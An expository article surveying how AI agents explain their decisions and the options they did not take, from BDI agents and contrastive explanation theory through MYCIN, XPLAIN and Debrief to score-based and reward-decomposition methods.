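# How AI agents explain their decisions and the options they did not take

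## What an account of a choice draws on

Explaining the decisions of AI agents is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. An agent is a program or robot that pursues goals over time by choosing actions. Most work in the field concerns machine-learning models, as Winikoff observes in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), and typically tries to identify which parts of the input led to a prediction. But people ask an agent why it did what it did, why it left something undone, and what it would have done had the facts been different. To answer, the agent has to select a few items from everything that entered the decision. It can select badly by giving reasons that did not produce the action, or by giving the asker too little or too much information.

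An agent deliberates when it weighs possible actions before taking one. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, contrasts deliberative agents with reactive ones. A deliberative agent keeps a model of the world, predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. A reactive agent responds to each stimulus with a simple behaviour and needs no model, so it has little to report about alternatives. The most widely used deliberative design is the BDI agent, whose programmers give it explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to).

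### An agent goes for coffee

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee and knows three ways to get it. The kitchen has a free machine that makes a coffee substitute and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee for free, but she has to be there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The agent cares most about getting real coffee, then about saving money, then about a short walk, so it ranks the office first, the shop second and the kitchen last. (The paper also lets the order of the office and shop change with circumstances, such as how much money the agent has.) Today a staff card is available, the agent has money, and Ann is out, so the agent goes to the shop.

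The decision record is everything that the agent stored about this choice, or that someone could recover. It includes:

- the goal, and the three options with the condition that each depends on;
- the agent's beliefs about those conditions;
- the quality, cost and distance attached to each option, and the order of priorities;
- the single actions inside each option (go to the shop, pay, get the coffee), with what each requires and brings about;
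- the trace, meaning the sequence of actions that the agent performed.

BDI programs often store the options in a goal-plan tree. "Get coffee" is the root, the three options are branches below it, and each branch ends in single actions. The mechanism in *Why Bad Coffee?* builds a short answer from this material: the agent had money, Ann was not in her office, and the agent preferred the shop to the kitchen.

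### How an action comes to be omitted

That answer includes two kinds of untaken option. The office was unavailable because Ann was absent, while the kitchen was available but not as good. Small changes to the story would add at least four more kinds.

| Why the action did not happen | In the coffee case | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| It was impossible | Ann is out, so her machine is out of reach | The condition that failed |
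| The agent preferred something else | A card is available, but the kitchen's coffee is poor | The ranking, and the attribute that settled it |
| A rule forbade it | Visitors may not use the kitchen machine | The rule, and why it applied and prevailed |
| The agent tried and failed | The agent reaches the office just after Ann has left for a meeting | The history of attempts |
| The agent lacked information | It does not know whether Ann is in, and does not go to look | What it did not know, and why it did not find out |
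| The agent never considered it | There is a vending machine downstairs, and no plan for using it | How the agent came by its options |

Norms are flexible constraints, as Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues put it in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, and an agent can violate them. With a card, the agent could have run the kitchen machine even if a rule forbade it. But a program could easily store "forbidden" and "impossible" in the same way, as a condition that came out false. If the agent then says "I couldn't" about a forbidden option, the asker never gets the chance to question the rule.

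Missing information can be similarly hard to detect from an agent's behaviour. A BDI agent of this kind treats an option as applicable only when it believes the option's condition holds, so it will skip the office if it believes Ann is out, and also if it has no belief about where she is. In the second case, "Ann was out" would be a false report of the agent's reason, and a message that she was in would have been enough to change the outcome.

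The vending machine is the hardest case because even a complete and correct list of the options considered would show only that it is missing. The programmer may have written no plan for it, the agent may not have known it existed, or a search for options may have stopped too early. Only information about how the agent generated its options can distinguish these explanations. Asking about the machine by name doesn't help either, because Winikoff's 2026 mechanism for such questions counts an alternative as valid only if it shares a choice point in the tree with the action taken.

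### Explaining, justifying, and what the asker wants to know

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question. Applied to a decision, that means an account of how the agent came to it. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or acceptable, and it need not describe the actual process. "The shop has the best coffee" is a fine justification of the trip, and true. It is a bad explanation, because this agent would have gone to Ann's office had she been in. (Researchers disagree about whether a good justification can stand in for a view of the process itself.)

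The wording of the question changes what counts as an answer.

"Why did you go to the shop?" (why X?) takes the trip for granted and, read plainly, asks for everything behind it.

"Why didn't you go to Ann's office?" (why not F?) is about an omitted action. The answer can simply be that Ann was absent, without mentioning the shop. This kind of question also makes sense when no other action replaced the omitted one. For example, an agent that went to the shop could also have left Ann a note, so a user can ask why it didn't.

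"Why the shop rather than the kitchen?" is a contrastive question. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Lipton's Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also adopts as its starting point, requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. The agent's preference for real coffee explains why it chose the shop over the kitchen, and Ann's absence explains why it chose the shop over the office. "I wanted coffee" explains neither choice, because it is an equally good reason for going to any of the three.

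"What if Ann had been in?" is a hypothetical question. Winikoff separates it from the contrastive question because a contrastive question is still about something the agent did. The agent may be able to answer a "rather than" question from stored reasons, but a "what if" question may require it to decide again with one belief changed. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) instead puts "why not" and "what if" in one class and adds a class for "how", meaning how to change the system so that it produces a better outcome from the same information.

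Miller holds that people's why-questions are contrastive even when the foil is unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, think that people also ask genuine plain-fact questions out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports another objection, from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanation is always contrastive and adds that traditional theories could cope even if it is. Whichever view is right, an agent's designer has a problem, because someone who asks only "why the shop?" may well have expected something else, and the agent has to guess what. Treating the foil as "not going to the shop" doesn't solve this because, as Lipton showed, answering that question would again require giving all the causes.

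### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle, in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (2000), sorts the reasons people give for their own and others' intentional actions into desires, beliefs and valuings. Desires can be fulfilled, and beliefs can be true or false. Valuings are likings, dislikes and attitudes, such as enjoying skiing, which cannot be fulfilled or be true or false. The coffee answer can use all three: the agent wanted coffee, believed that Ann was out, and liked the shop's coffee better than the kitchen's. Knobe and Malle report that people most often explain intentional behaviour by giving such reasons.

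Several of Malle's examples are omissions. Anne didn't bring the gift because she thought Ben would bring it (a belief), and she didn't call Ben because she wanted him to call first (a desire). Someone said nothing because they didn't know the answer, which Malle also codes as a belief. He codes obligations as desires because he thinks "I had to" implies a higher-order desire to meet the obligation. That may work for sorting conversations, but it suits rule-following agents poorly because it blurs the difference between a forbidden action and an unwanted one.

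Malle also holds that a consideration counts as a reason only if the person was at least dimly aware of it when deciding and regarded it as reasonable grounds for acting. Earlier causes belong to what he calls the causal history of reasons. For example, Jarron gave in because he is good-natured, although he was not thinking about his good nature at the time. Similarly, an agent with no belief, desire or valuing about the vending machine had no reason for passing it over, so only the history of how its options arose can explain why it did.

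All this describes how people talk about behaviour, and Miller notes that beliefs and desires may not be the true causes of human action. A BDI agent's beliefs and goals, however, are data that the program uses to choose, so an explanation in Malle's terms can be literally true of it.

### Choosing what to leave out

An explanation can't usefully include the whole record, because even simple events have too many causes. Miller describes a diagram by the psychologist Denis Hilton that maps a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. It has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people who explain the accident mention only a handful. Miller thinks that showing someone a causal chain leaves them to work out the explanation themselves.

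Explanations drawn from the coffee tree can also be too long. In one of Winikoff's examples, the agent gets its own staff card to use in the kitchen. A colleague's card is also available, the agent has money, and Ann is out. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" lists six factors, including Ann's absence and the agent's preference for the kitchen over the shop. The answer to "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?" lists two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. In his experiments with people, a full explanation did worse than none in some situations. But Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

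A selection therefore has to pass several tests. First, it must be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. The obvious risk is that someone constructs an explanation afterwards without following the original reasoning.

The next two tests are logical. A set of facts is sufficient if it determines the decision regardless of the other facts. A single factor is necessary if changing it alone would change the decision. On the day the agent goes to the shop, assuming it wants coffee and has only its three options, three facts are together sufficient: it has money, Ann is out, and it prefers the shop to the kitchen. It would go to the shop with or without a staff card, so the answer can omit the card. Each of the three facts is also necessary. The agent would use the kitchen if it had no money or preferred the kitchen to the shop, and it would go to Ann's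 office if she were in.

Now take the staff card away. Two separate facts rule out the kitchen, the missing card and the poor coffee, and neither is necessary any longer, because if either one changed, the other would still keep the agent away. There are also two sufficient sets, one for each fact, and each includes the money and Ann's absence. Miller reports a measure by Chockler and Halpern that gives such cases a number. A cause has responsibility 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome hangs on that cause. Ann's absence scores 1. The missing card scores 1/2, because one other thing, the preference, would have to change first. An answer that names only the missing card is true, and it leaves the asker thinking that a borrowed card would have sent the agent to the kitchen. (Formal work on minimal sets of facts deals with this kind of case.)

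The answer should also be short and fit what the asker does not know. Miller cites Hilton's example of the Challenger shuttle explosion. "Faulty seals" explains it better than "oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certain and the seals only likely, because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. Similarly, a colleague who has just watched Ann leave does not need to hear that she is out. Miller also reviews work by McClure and Hilton, who found that a precondition matters more in an explanation when its absence prevented the action. In their example, Fred wanted a coffee but did not have enough money.

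These tests pull against each other. Kulesza and colleagues, in an experiment that Miller describes, gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (is it correct?) and completeness (does it name all the causes?). Explanations with both built the most accurate picture of the system but cost the most effort, and people least liked the ones that were sound and incomplete. The conflict between fit and faithfulness worries me-

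[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above should be deleted; the paragraph continues here.]

Fit and faithfulness can conflict more seriously when the aim is to win a person's trust. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may then work better than the true cause. People's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

### What the agent has to remember

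None of these tests can be applied to reasons that nobody kept. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, imagine a robot that carries out a mission alone and then answers a supervisor's questions about it. They require four abilities of it:

1. It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected of each.
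2. It can report which actions it executed, in more or less detail, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
3. It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
4. It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

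The first ability covers the kitchen, and the third covers a wasted walk to Ann's office. Both depend on an episodic memory, which stores the agent's own past. This memory has to hold the states, actions and values the agent considered while planning, what it then did, and the anomalies that made it revise the plan. It also has to hold the reasons for each selection and whether they concerned a single step or a whole path.

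In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements. They wanted to judge such systems partly by people's ratings and partly by whether people could predict the agent's behaviour better after talking to it, which is harder to inflate. Of the four requirements, the one on hindsight is closest to the vending machine case. An agent that looks back for a better course of action may find an option it never considered, but its memory will contain no reason for having missed it.

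## Rule traces and reruns of a decision, 1970s to 1990s

Much of the early work on explanation concerned expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb to a case. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its explanations started as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, added a command called RULE that printed the rule behind the program's current question as LISP code. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), recounts how the group realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW, and together the two commands let users examine the whole chain of reasoning.

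### Up and down the chain

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tries each rule that can conclude something about identity, one after another. When a rule depends on a fact the program lacks, finding that fact becomes a new goal, which the program pursues by trying more rules or asking the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program records this process in a history tree. Each node holds a goal and the rules tried for it, and shows whether each rule succeeded or which condition failed. The WHY command moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it. The rules use only 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program can translate any rule in the tree into English.

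In one exchange that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN answers that the information will help determine the organism's category, and quotes Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of .8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level in its reasoning, explaining that Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity. The physician then moves back down by asking HOW MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. Rule 027 supported this at .8 and gave .2 to the rival possibility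 that the organism cannot grow in oxygen at all. When the physician finally asks HOW about the staining test, MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites the physician's earlier answer by number.

The exchange includes only three rules from the tree. For example, MYCIN had also tried Rule 009, which would have identified the organism as Neisseria, but the rule failed. Neither WHY answer includes it, because WHY prints only the rule that directly links one goal to the next. This keeps the answers short, but a rule's closeness in the tree doesn't show how much it mattered. MYCIN does list every rule that contributed to a conclusion. In another example, three rules raise the certainty that an organism is E. coli to .47, then .55, then .74, and the answer doesn't single out any of them.

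### Why a conclusion was missing

Physicians could also ask, in ordinary English, about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. The program retrieved every rule that could have produced the conclusion, then checked the history tree to see what had stopped each one. In one example, a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, and it found one such rule, Rule 033. When asked for more detail, it answered that the rule required a round organism and that this one was already known not to be round. When asked again, it explained that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

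The same method can explain why MYCIN did not ask a question. In one case, it did not ask for a blood count. Only Rule 109 would have used the count, to determine whether the organism was a contaminant, and MYCIN never needed to establish this. The physician has to ask several questions to get the full explanation, because each answer goes back only one step.

These answers are faithful, but they have two gaps. MYCIN reports the condition that made a rule fail, and if a second condition was also false, the physician may never learn of it, as with the coffee agent's missing staff card. The method also can't explain a missing rule. If the developers wrote no rule for an organism, the search finds nothing, and the tree doesn't show why they left it out. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical rules, kept the explanation features almost unchanged, so the expert systems that developers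 built with it inherited both gaps.

### When a true trace does not justify

William Clancey ran into a different problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program, GUIDON. He had expected to reuse the explanation facility, and it turned out to do very little for a student. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, which became a journal article in 1983, puts this down to what the rules' authors knew and had not recorded. (He had once labelled his own printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", as Clancey later recalled with some embarrassment.)

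One MYCIN rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program does not contain this reason and does not need it to choose drugs correctly. Quoting the rule faithfully explains why the program withheld tetracycline, but it does not help a physician decide whether to make an exception for a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification.

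Strategy is missing too. Rule 535 treats alcoholism as evidence for certain causes of meningitis. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last of the rule's five conditions is the evidence the rule is meant to weigh. The age condition keeps the program from asking the physician a silly question about a child's drinking. Because the first condition comes before the third, the program establishes that the infection is meningitis before it considers whether it is bacterial, a sensible strategy of going from the general to the specific. But all five conditions have the same form, so a trace doesn't show that they serve different purposes.

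MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so the order of its questions sometimes reflects no strategy. It may ask about crowded housing before alcoholism simply because Rule 533 comes before Rule 535, and a completely faithful explanation of that order would cite only the rule numbers.

Clancey doubts that the rules leave out steps in the experts' reasoning. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or took so long and were so tentative that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had gone through. The explanation about bones and teeth therefore justifies the rule, but nobody need have thought of it when making the decision. A justification can be useful even if it is false. Medical students had long learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists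 have since discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid.

Clancey describes a program that adds some of the missing knowledge to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program sets aside conditions that only establish the context or screen out pointless questions. In the vast majority of rules this leaves one condition, which the program links to a step in the usual course of an infection. For Rule 535, it selects one factor out of five, alcoholism, and explains that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and that it weakens the patient's defences. This selection depends on labels that MYCIN never had. Clancey also rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which states strategy in separate, general rules, such as one for pursuing unusual causes.

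Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) wanted programs to match the amount of causal explanation to the user's expertise. Their prototype chose which parts of a causal chain to show using ratings of each concept's complexity and importance, which someone also had to supply.

### Keeping a record of how the program was made

At MIT, William Swartout was working on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is toxic in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. They asked how it worked, what its questions meant, and why its advice was reasonable. The existing version could not justify its advice. When a user asked why it requested a calcium level, it replied only that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

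Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argues that the programmer had the missing reasons in mind while writing the code but did not include them in it. His solution was to have a computer write the Advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN's automatic programmer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations. It uses a domain model, which contains medical facts, and domain principles, which contain methods. One fact in the model is that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. Another is that too much digitalis has the same effect. One of the principles is that if a finding adds to a danger the drug also causes, the Advisor should check for that finding and lower the dose if it is present.

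The automatic programmer compares this principle with the model, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, writes a check for each, and saves a record of the match. When a physician later asks why the Advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the step in that record and prints the causal argument, followed by what the Advisor will do. If the next question is about calcium, it gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity. XPLAIN leaves out bookkeeping steps, which its developers have marked as of interest only to programmers.

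Rebuilding the Advisor also exposed a medical mistake. The old version treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis, so it reduced the dose. Its trace showed this reasoning accurately. But myxedema did not satisfy the new principle, which requires the effects of the finding and the drug to add up. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

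But XPLAIN could not explain constraints of that kind. It was better at explaining why a check was in the program than why one was missing. A physician who asked why myxedema was no longer on the list would have got no answer, even though the reason was medical.

XPLAIN's explanations also mix what the program does with why it was written that way. During a consultation, the Advisor only compares the potassium level with a threshold. The text about heart rhythms describes how that comparison got into the program. This argument is faithful to the program's origins, which can't be said of a rationale written afterwards. But it is only as sound as the domain model, and people have to write the model and the principles before XPLAIN can derive anything. Swartout considered working backwards from a finished program to its reasons, but he expected this to take just as much knowledge and to allow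 more than one interpretation.

### Running the decision again

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, takes another route. His system, Debrief, explains the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot, and it finds the reasons by experiment. Suppose the pilot has fired on an enemy aircraft and a user asks why it started using its weapons. Debrief proceeds as follows:

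1. During the mission, it has stored each decision that the developers marked as explainable, along with whatever had changed in the agent's memory since the last one. It now uses these notes to reconstruct the situation.
2. It disconnects a copy of the decision process from the simulated aircraft and runs it in that situation, to check that the agent again chooses to use its weapons. If it doesn't, the stored situation may already include effects of the decision, and Debrief looks for a version between this one and the one before.
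3. It removes one item from the situation and runs the decision again. If the agent now does something else, the item mattered.
4. If the item is a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, it tests the object's properties in the same way.
5. It reports the items that mattered, and can add what the agent would have done under slightly different circumstances.

In Johnson's example, the agent fired partly because it had chosen a path for the interception. The alternative was to fly towards the enemy to close the distance. The user can then ask about a belief behind the decision, such as that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief traces this belief to three facts: the aircraft was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

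Rerunning a decision selects reasons without a domain model like those used in medical systems, and it leaves out the individual rules that fired. Developers still have to specify what the agent's memory contains and which decisions to store, but not how the agent uses that information, because the reruns show this.

Debrief limits the number of reruns by using the learning mechanism of Soar, the architecture on which the pilot runs. After each rerun, Soar saves a general rule about which situations lead to which decision, and Debrief needs another rerun only when no saved rule applies. The weapons decision took seven reruns of altered situations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which of its properties did. Johnson says that without the learning, Debrief would need a long series of reruns, most of them uninformative. Storage is modest because a typical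 mission adds several hundred memory rules, while a full trace would have to record more than 6,000 rule firings. In an altered situation, the agent may restore a deleted fact by working it out again, or get stuck because the situation no longer makes sense, and Debrief has to detect both problems.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour. They often wanted to question the beliefs it cited, which is why Johnson added explanations of beliefs. These were early, informal evaluations, and the pilots' approval does not establish that Debrief found all the reasons. (Trainees were among the intended users, as they were for later military explanation systems.)

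Johnson notes that the method can miss decisions that depended on something being absent. There is then nothing to delete, and Soar cannot always trace such conditions. Developers can work around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown".

Another blind spot follows from removing items one at a time. Suppose that either the electronic identification or the surveillance plane's confirmation had been enough to permit the attack. As with the two facts that kept the coffee agent out of the kitchen, removing either one changes nothing, so Debrief would report neither, although the agent would have held its fire without both. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 20 items make 190 pairs, and three facts that could each do the job would still slip through. Testing every combination of 20 items would take more than a million runs. (Later formal work looks for small sets of reasons directly.)

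A rule trace of the same attack would show which identification the agent had used, but not that the other would have led to the same decision. So the trace leaves out one of the two reasons, and the rerun leaves out both. A trace is still the better evidence of which rules fired. To select what mattered, the systems of this period needed either knowledge that people had added or another run of the decision.

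## Reasons taken from scores and weights, from the 1990s

An agent that follows rules can explain a decision by citing one rule that fired or one condition that failed. Many agents instead score each option on several attributes, multiply each score by a weight for how much the attribute matters, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Every attribute is part of every total, so a trace of the calculation includes all of them.

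Suppose, as an invented example, that the coffee agent works this way. It prefers the shop to the kitchen machine, with these differences in points after weighting:

| Attribute | Shop minus kitchen |
|---|---|
| Quality | +4 |
| Speed | +3 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Cost | −5 |
| Distance | −1 |

The shop gains 8 points and loses 6, so it wins by 2. The agent could answer "why the shop rather than the kitchen?" by giving its complete record, but three options and five attributes already make 15 scores and five weights, and the asker would have to do the sums. The weights can also mislead. If temperature had the largest weight but both places served equally hot coffee, temperature would have made no difference to the choice.

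### Mentioning what stands out

In 1994 David Klein and Edward Shortliffe, whose RULE command had started MYCIN's explanations, proposed a way to find the attributes worth mentioning. Carenini and Moore (2006), in *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, adapted it for programs that advise or persuade people. To compare two options, the rule works as follows:

1. For each attribute, multiply its weight by the difference between the two options' scores, and ignore the sign. The result measures how compelling the attribute is.
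2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these results over all the attributes.
3. Mention an attribute only if its result exceeds the mean by more than *k* standard deviations, where the designer chooses *k*.

A similar measure for a single option takes the larger of the attribute's contribution above the worst possible score and its shortfall from the best, so a very bad score can be as compelling as a very good one.

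In the coffee example, the five results are 4, 3, 1, 5 and 1, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If *k* is 1, only cost passes, so the explanation gives the shop's high price as the agent's only reason for going there. If *k* is 0.5, quality passes too, but 4 points of quality don't outweigh 5 points of cost. The explanation makes sense only when *k* drops to 0 and speed passes as well. The rule selects the factors that stand out, which may not be enough to explain the choice.

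*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar filter for a robot that travels through a building with a human companion. The robot's controller contains procedures called Advisors, each of which scores every possible move from 0 to 10 on one criterion. Greedy favours moves towards the target, ElbowRoom favours distance from obstacles, Explorer favours unfamiliar places, and Convey favours small areas that the robot's earlier routes often crossed. The robot takes the move with the highest total score.

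To explain a move, the WHY program calculates each Advisor's support for it:

support = (mark for this move − the Advisor's mean mark) / standard deviation of the Advisor's marks

It drops any Advisor whose support is between −0.75 and 0.75. It puts the remaining supporters after "because" and the remaining opponents after "although". Korpan and colleagues give this example, in which the robot chooses move 4:

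| Advisor | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The robot explains that although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has been, it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target. Both reasons are real, but they don't fully explain why move 4 beat move 3, the runner-up. Greedy favors move 4 by 9 points, but Convey and Explorer cancel that lead by favoring move 3 by 8 points and 1 point. ElbowRoom's single point decides the choice, and WHY leaves ElbowRoom out. It also leaves out Convey, the strongest objection to move 4, because Convey's score for that move is close to Convey's own average.

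The companion can learn more by asking why the robot didn't take move 3. WHY then subtracts each Advisor's support for one move from its support for the other and mentions only differences greater than 1. By that rule it would mention Convey's support for move 3 and Greedy's support for move 4, but still not ElbowRoom. WHY can also answer "how sure are you?", based on how much the Advisors agree and how far the chosen move's total exceeds the average. In this example it answers that it isn't sure because its reasons conflict, which at least warns the companion that the choice was close.

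Some Advisors apply rules instead of giving marks, and can veto a move before the others mark it. If the companion asks about a vetoed move, WHY gives the reason for the veto, which distinguishes a blocked move from an outscored one. In a simulation with 230 destinations, the robot made 107,902 decisions, and WHY took less than 3 milliseconds on average to explain one. The Advisors disagreed in 67% of the decisions made by marks. Korpan and colleagues chose the cut-offs by inspecting thousands of decisions, and had not yet tested the explanations on people.

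### Enough reasons to settle the choice

In *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model* (2011), Christophe Labreuche objected that earlier work gave no formal justification for the arguments it selected, and he set out to supply one for models based on weights. Labreuche and Fossier later measured each attribute's influence on the decision in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*. They extended the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors, and showed that only one such measure meets their requirements. The measure ranks the attributes, but the agent must still decide how many to mention. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) broke a comparison into a sequence of preference swaps, each a simpler trade-off. They showed that the sequence can be arbitrarily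 long in general, but that its length is bounded when each attribute has only two reference levels.

An agent that acts repeatedly must also consider future rewards, because an action affects what it can do later. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. Usually a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies an action for every state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The best action is the one with the highest Q-value.

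Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the fewest parts of this expected total that guarantee that the recommended action is best. They rewrite the total as a sum of terms. Each term is the reward for a kind of situation multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to reach it. Their program then proceeds as follows:

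1. It groups together all the states that earn the same value of a reward variable, such as all those in which a student has met a degree requirement.
2. It calculates how often the agent can expect to reach each group if it takes the recommended action and then follows the best policy.
3. It works out how much each group adds to the total, and how much it would add if its reward were the lowest possible.
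4. It sorts the groups by the difference between those two amounts, and selects from the top until the following sum exceeds the Q-value of every other action:

   sum of the selected terms + sum over the rest of (expected visits × lowest reward)

5. It puts each selected term into a sentence template.

The second part of the sum gives each term left out of the explanation its lowest possible value. If the recommended action still scores best, the selected terms are sufficient in the same sense as a sufficient set of facts. In the worst case, the explanation has to include every term.

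Khan and colleagues tried this on a program that advises students which two optional courses to take. It estimates the students' chances of passing from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The model has 117.4 million states, but an explanation never needs more than four terms, because only two degree requirements earn rewards and each has two possible values. Of 182 recommendations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two. They also tried it on a program that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. That program has 19 possible terms, and none of 382 explanations used more than six. In both programs, explanations tended to need more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

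The guarantee applies to the numbers, but the sentences don't always convey it. In one explanation, the program recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as any other action. The program uses that wording whenever the recommended action's figure is the highest but less than twice the next highest. A student therefore can't tell whether the two courses are clearly ahead or only tied with another action, and a tie would be no reason to prefer them.

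Khan and colleagues showed 37 students five recommendations each, three with the program's explanations and two with explanations by human advisers. In 59% of the 111 ratings of the program's explanations, students said they could understand the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. Students initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds about nine. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned factors such as a student's interests or career plans, which the explanations could not include because they used only terms from the model. Students also kept asking why the recommended action was better than the one they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for both actions.

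### Weighing gains against losses

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), start from that comparison. They work with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn Q-values by trial and error. An agent usually receives its reward as one number, although designers often build that number from several parts, such as a penalty for crashing and a cost for fuel. Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the parts separate, so that the agent learns a Q-value Q_c for each type of reward *c*. The overall Q-value is the sum of these. For a state *s*, a chosen action *a*₁ and a foil *a*₂, the difference on each type is:

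Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the choice, and a negative one is a reason against it. The total disadvantage *d* is the sum of the negative differences, ignoring their signs. The positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than *d*:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M such that Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

To find it, the program adds the positive differences from the largest down until they exceed *d*. The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why the agent needed all of those reasons. It uses *v*, the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without the smallest one:

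MSX⁻ = the smallest set M such that Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v

In the invented coffee example, *d* is 5 + 1 = 6. Quality alone gives 4, which is too little, but quality and speed together give 7, so these two make up MSX⁺. Without speed the sum falls to 4, so *v* is 4. Cost, at 5, exceeds *v* by itself and is the only member of MSX⁻. The agent can therefore say that the shop's coffee is better and quicker to get, which outweighs its higher price, and can omit comfort and distance. If the asker wonders why speed matters, the reason is that better coffee alone would not have made up for the higher price.

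When the chosen action is better on every type, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, which shows the user that there was no trade-off. But their strict inequality, taken literally, requires at least one positive reason, so a programmer has to handle this case separately. They note that the earlier method of Khan and colleagues produces larger explanations because it assumes the worst about whatever it omits, while their own method uses the losses that the agent predicted.

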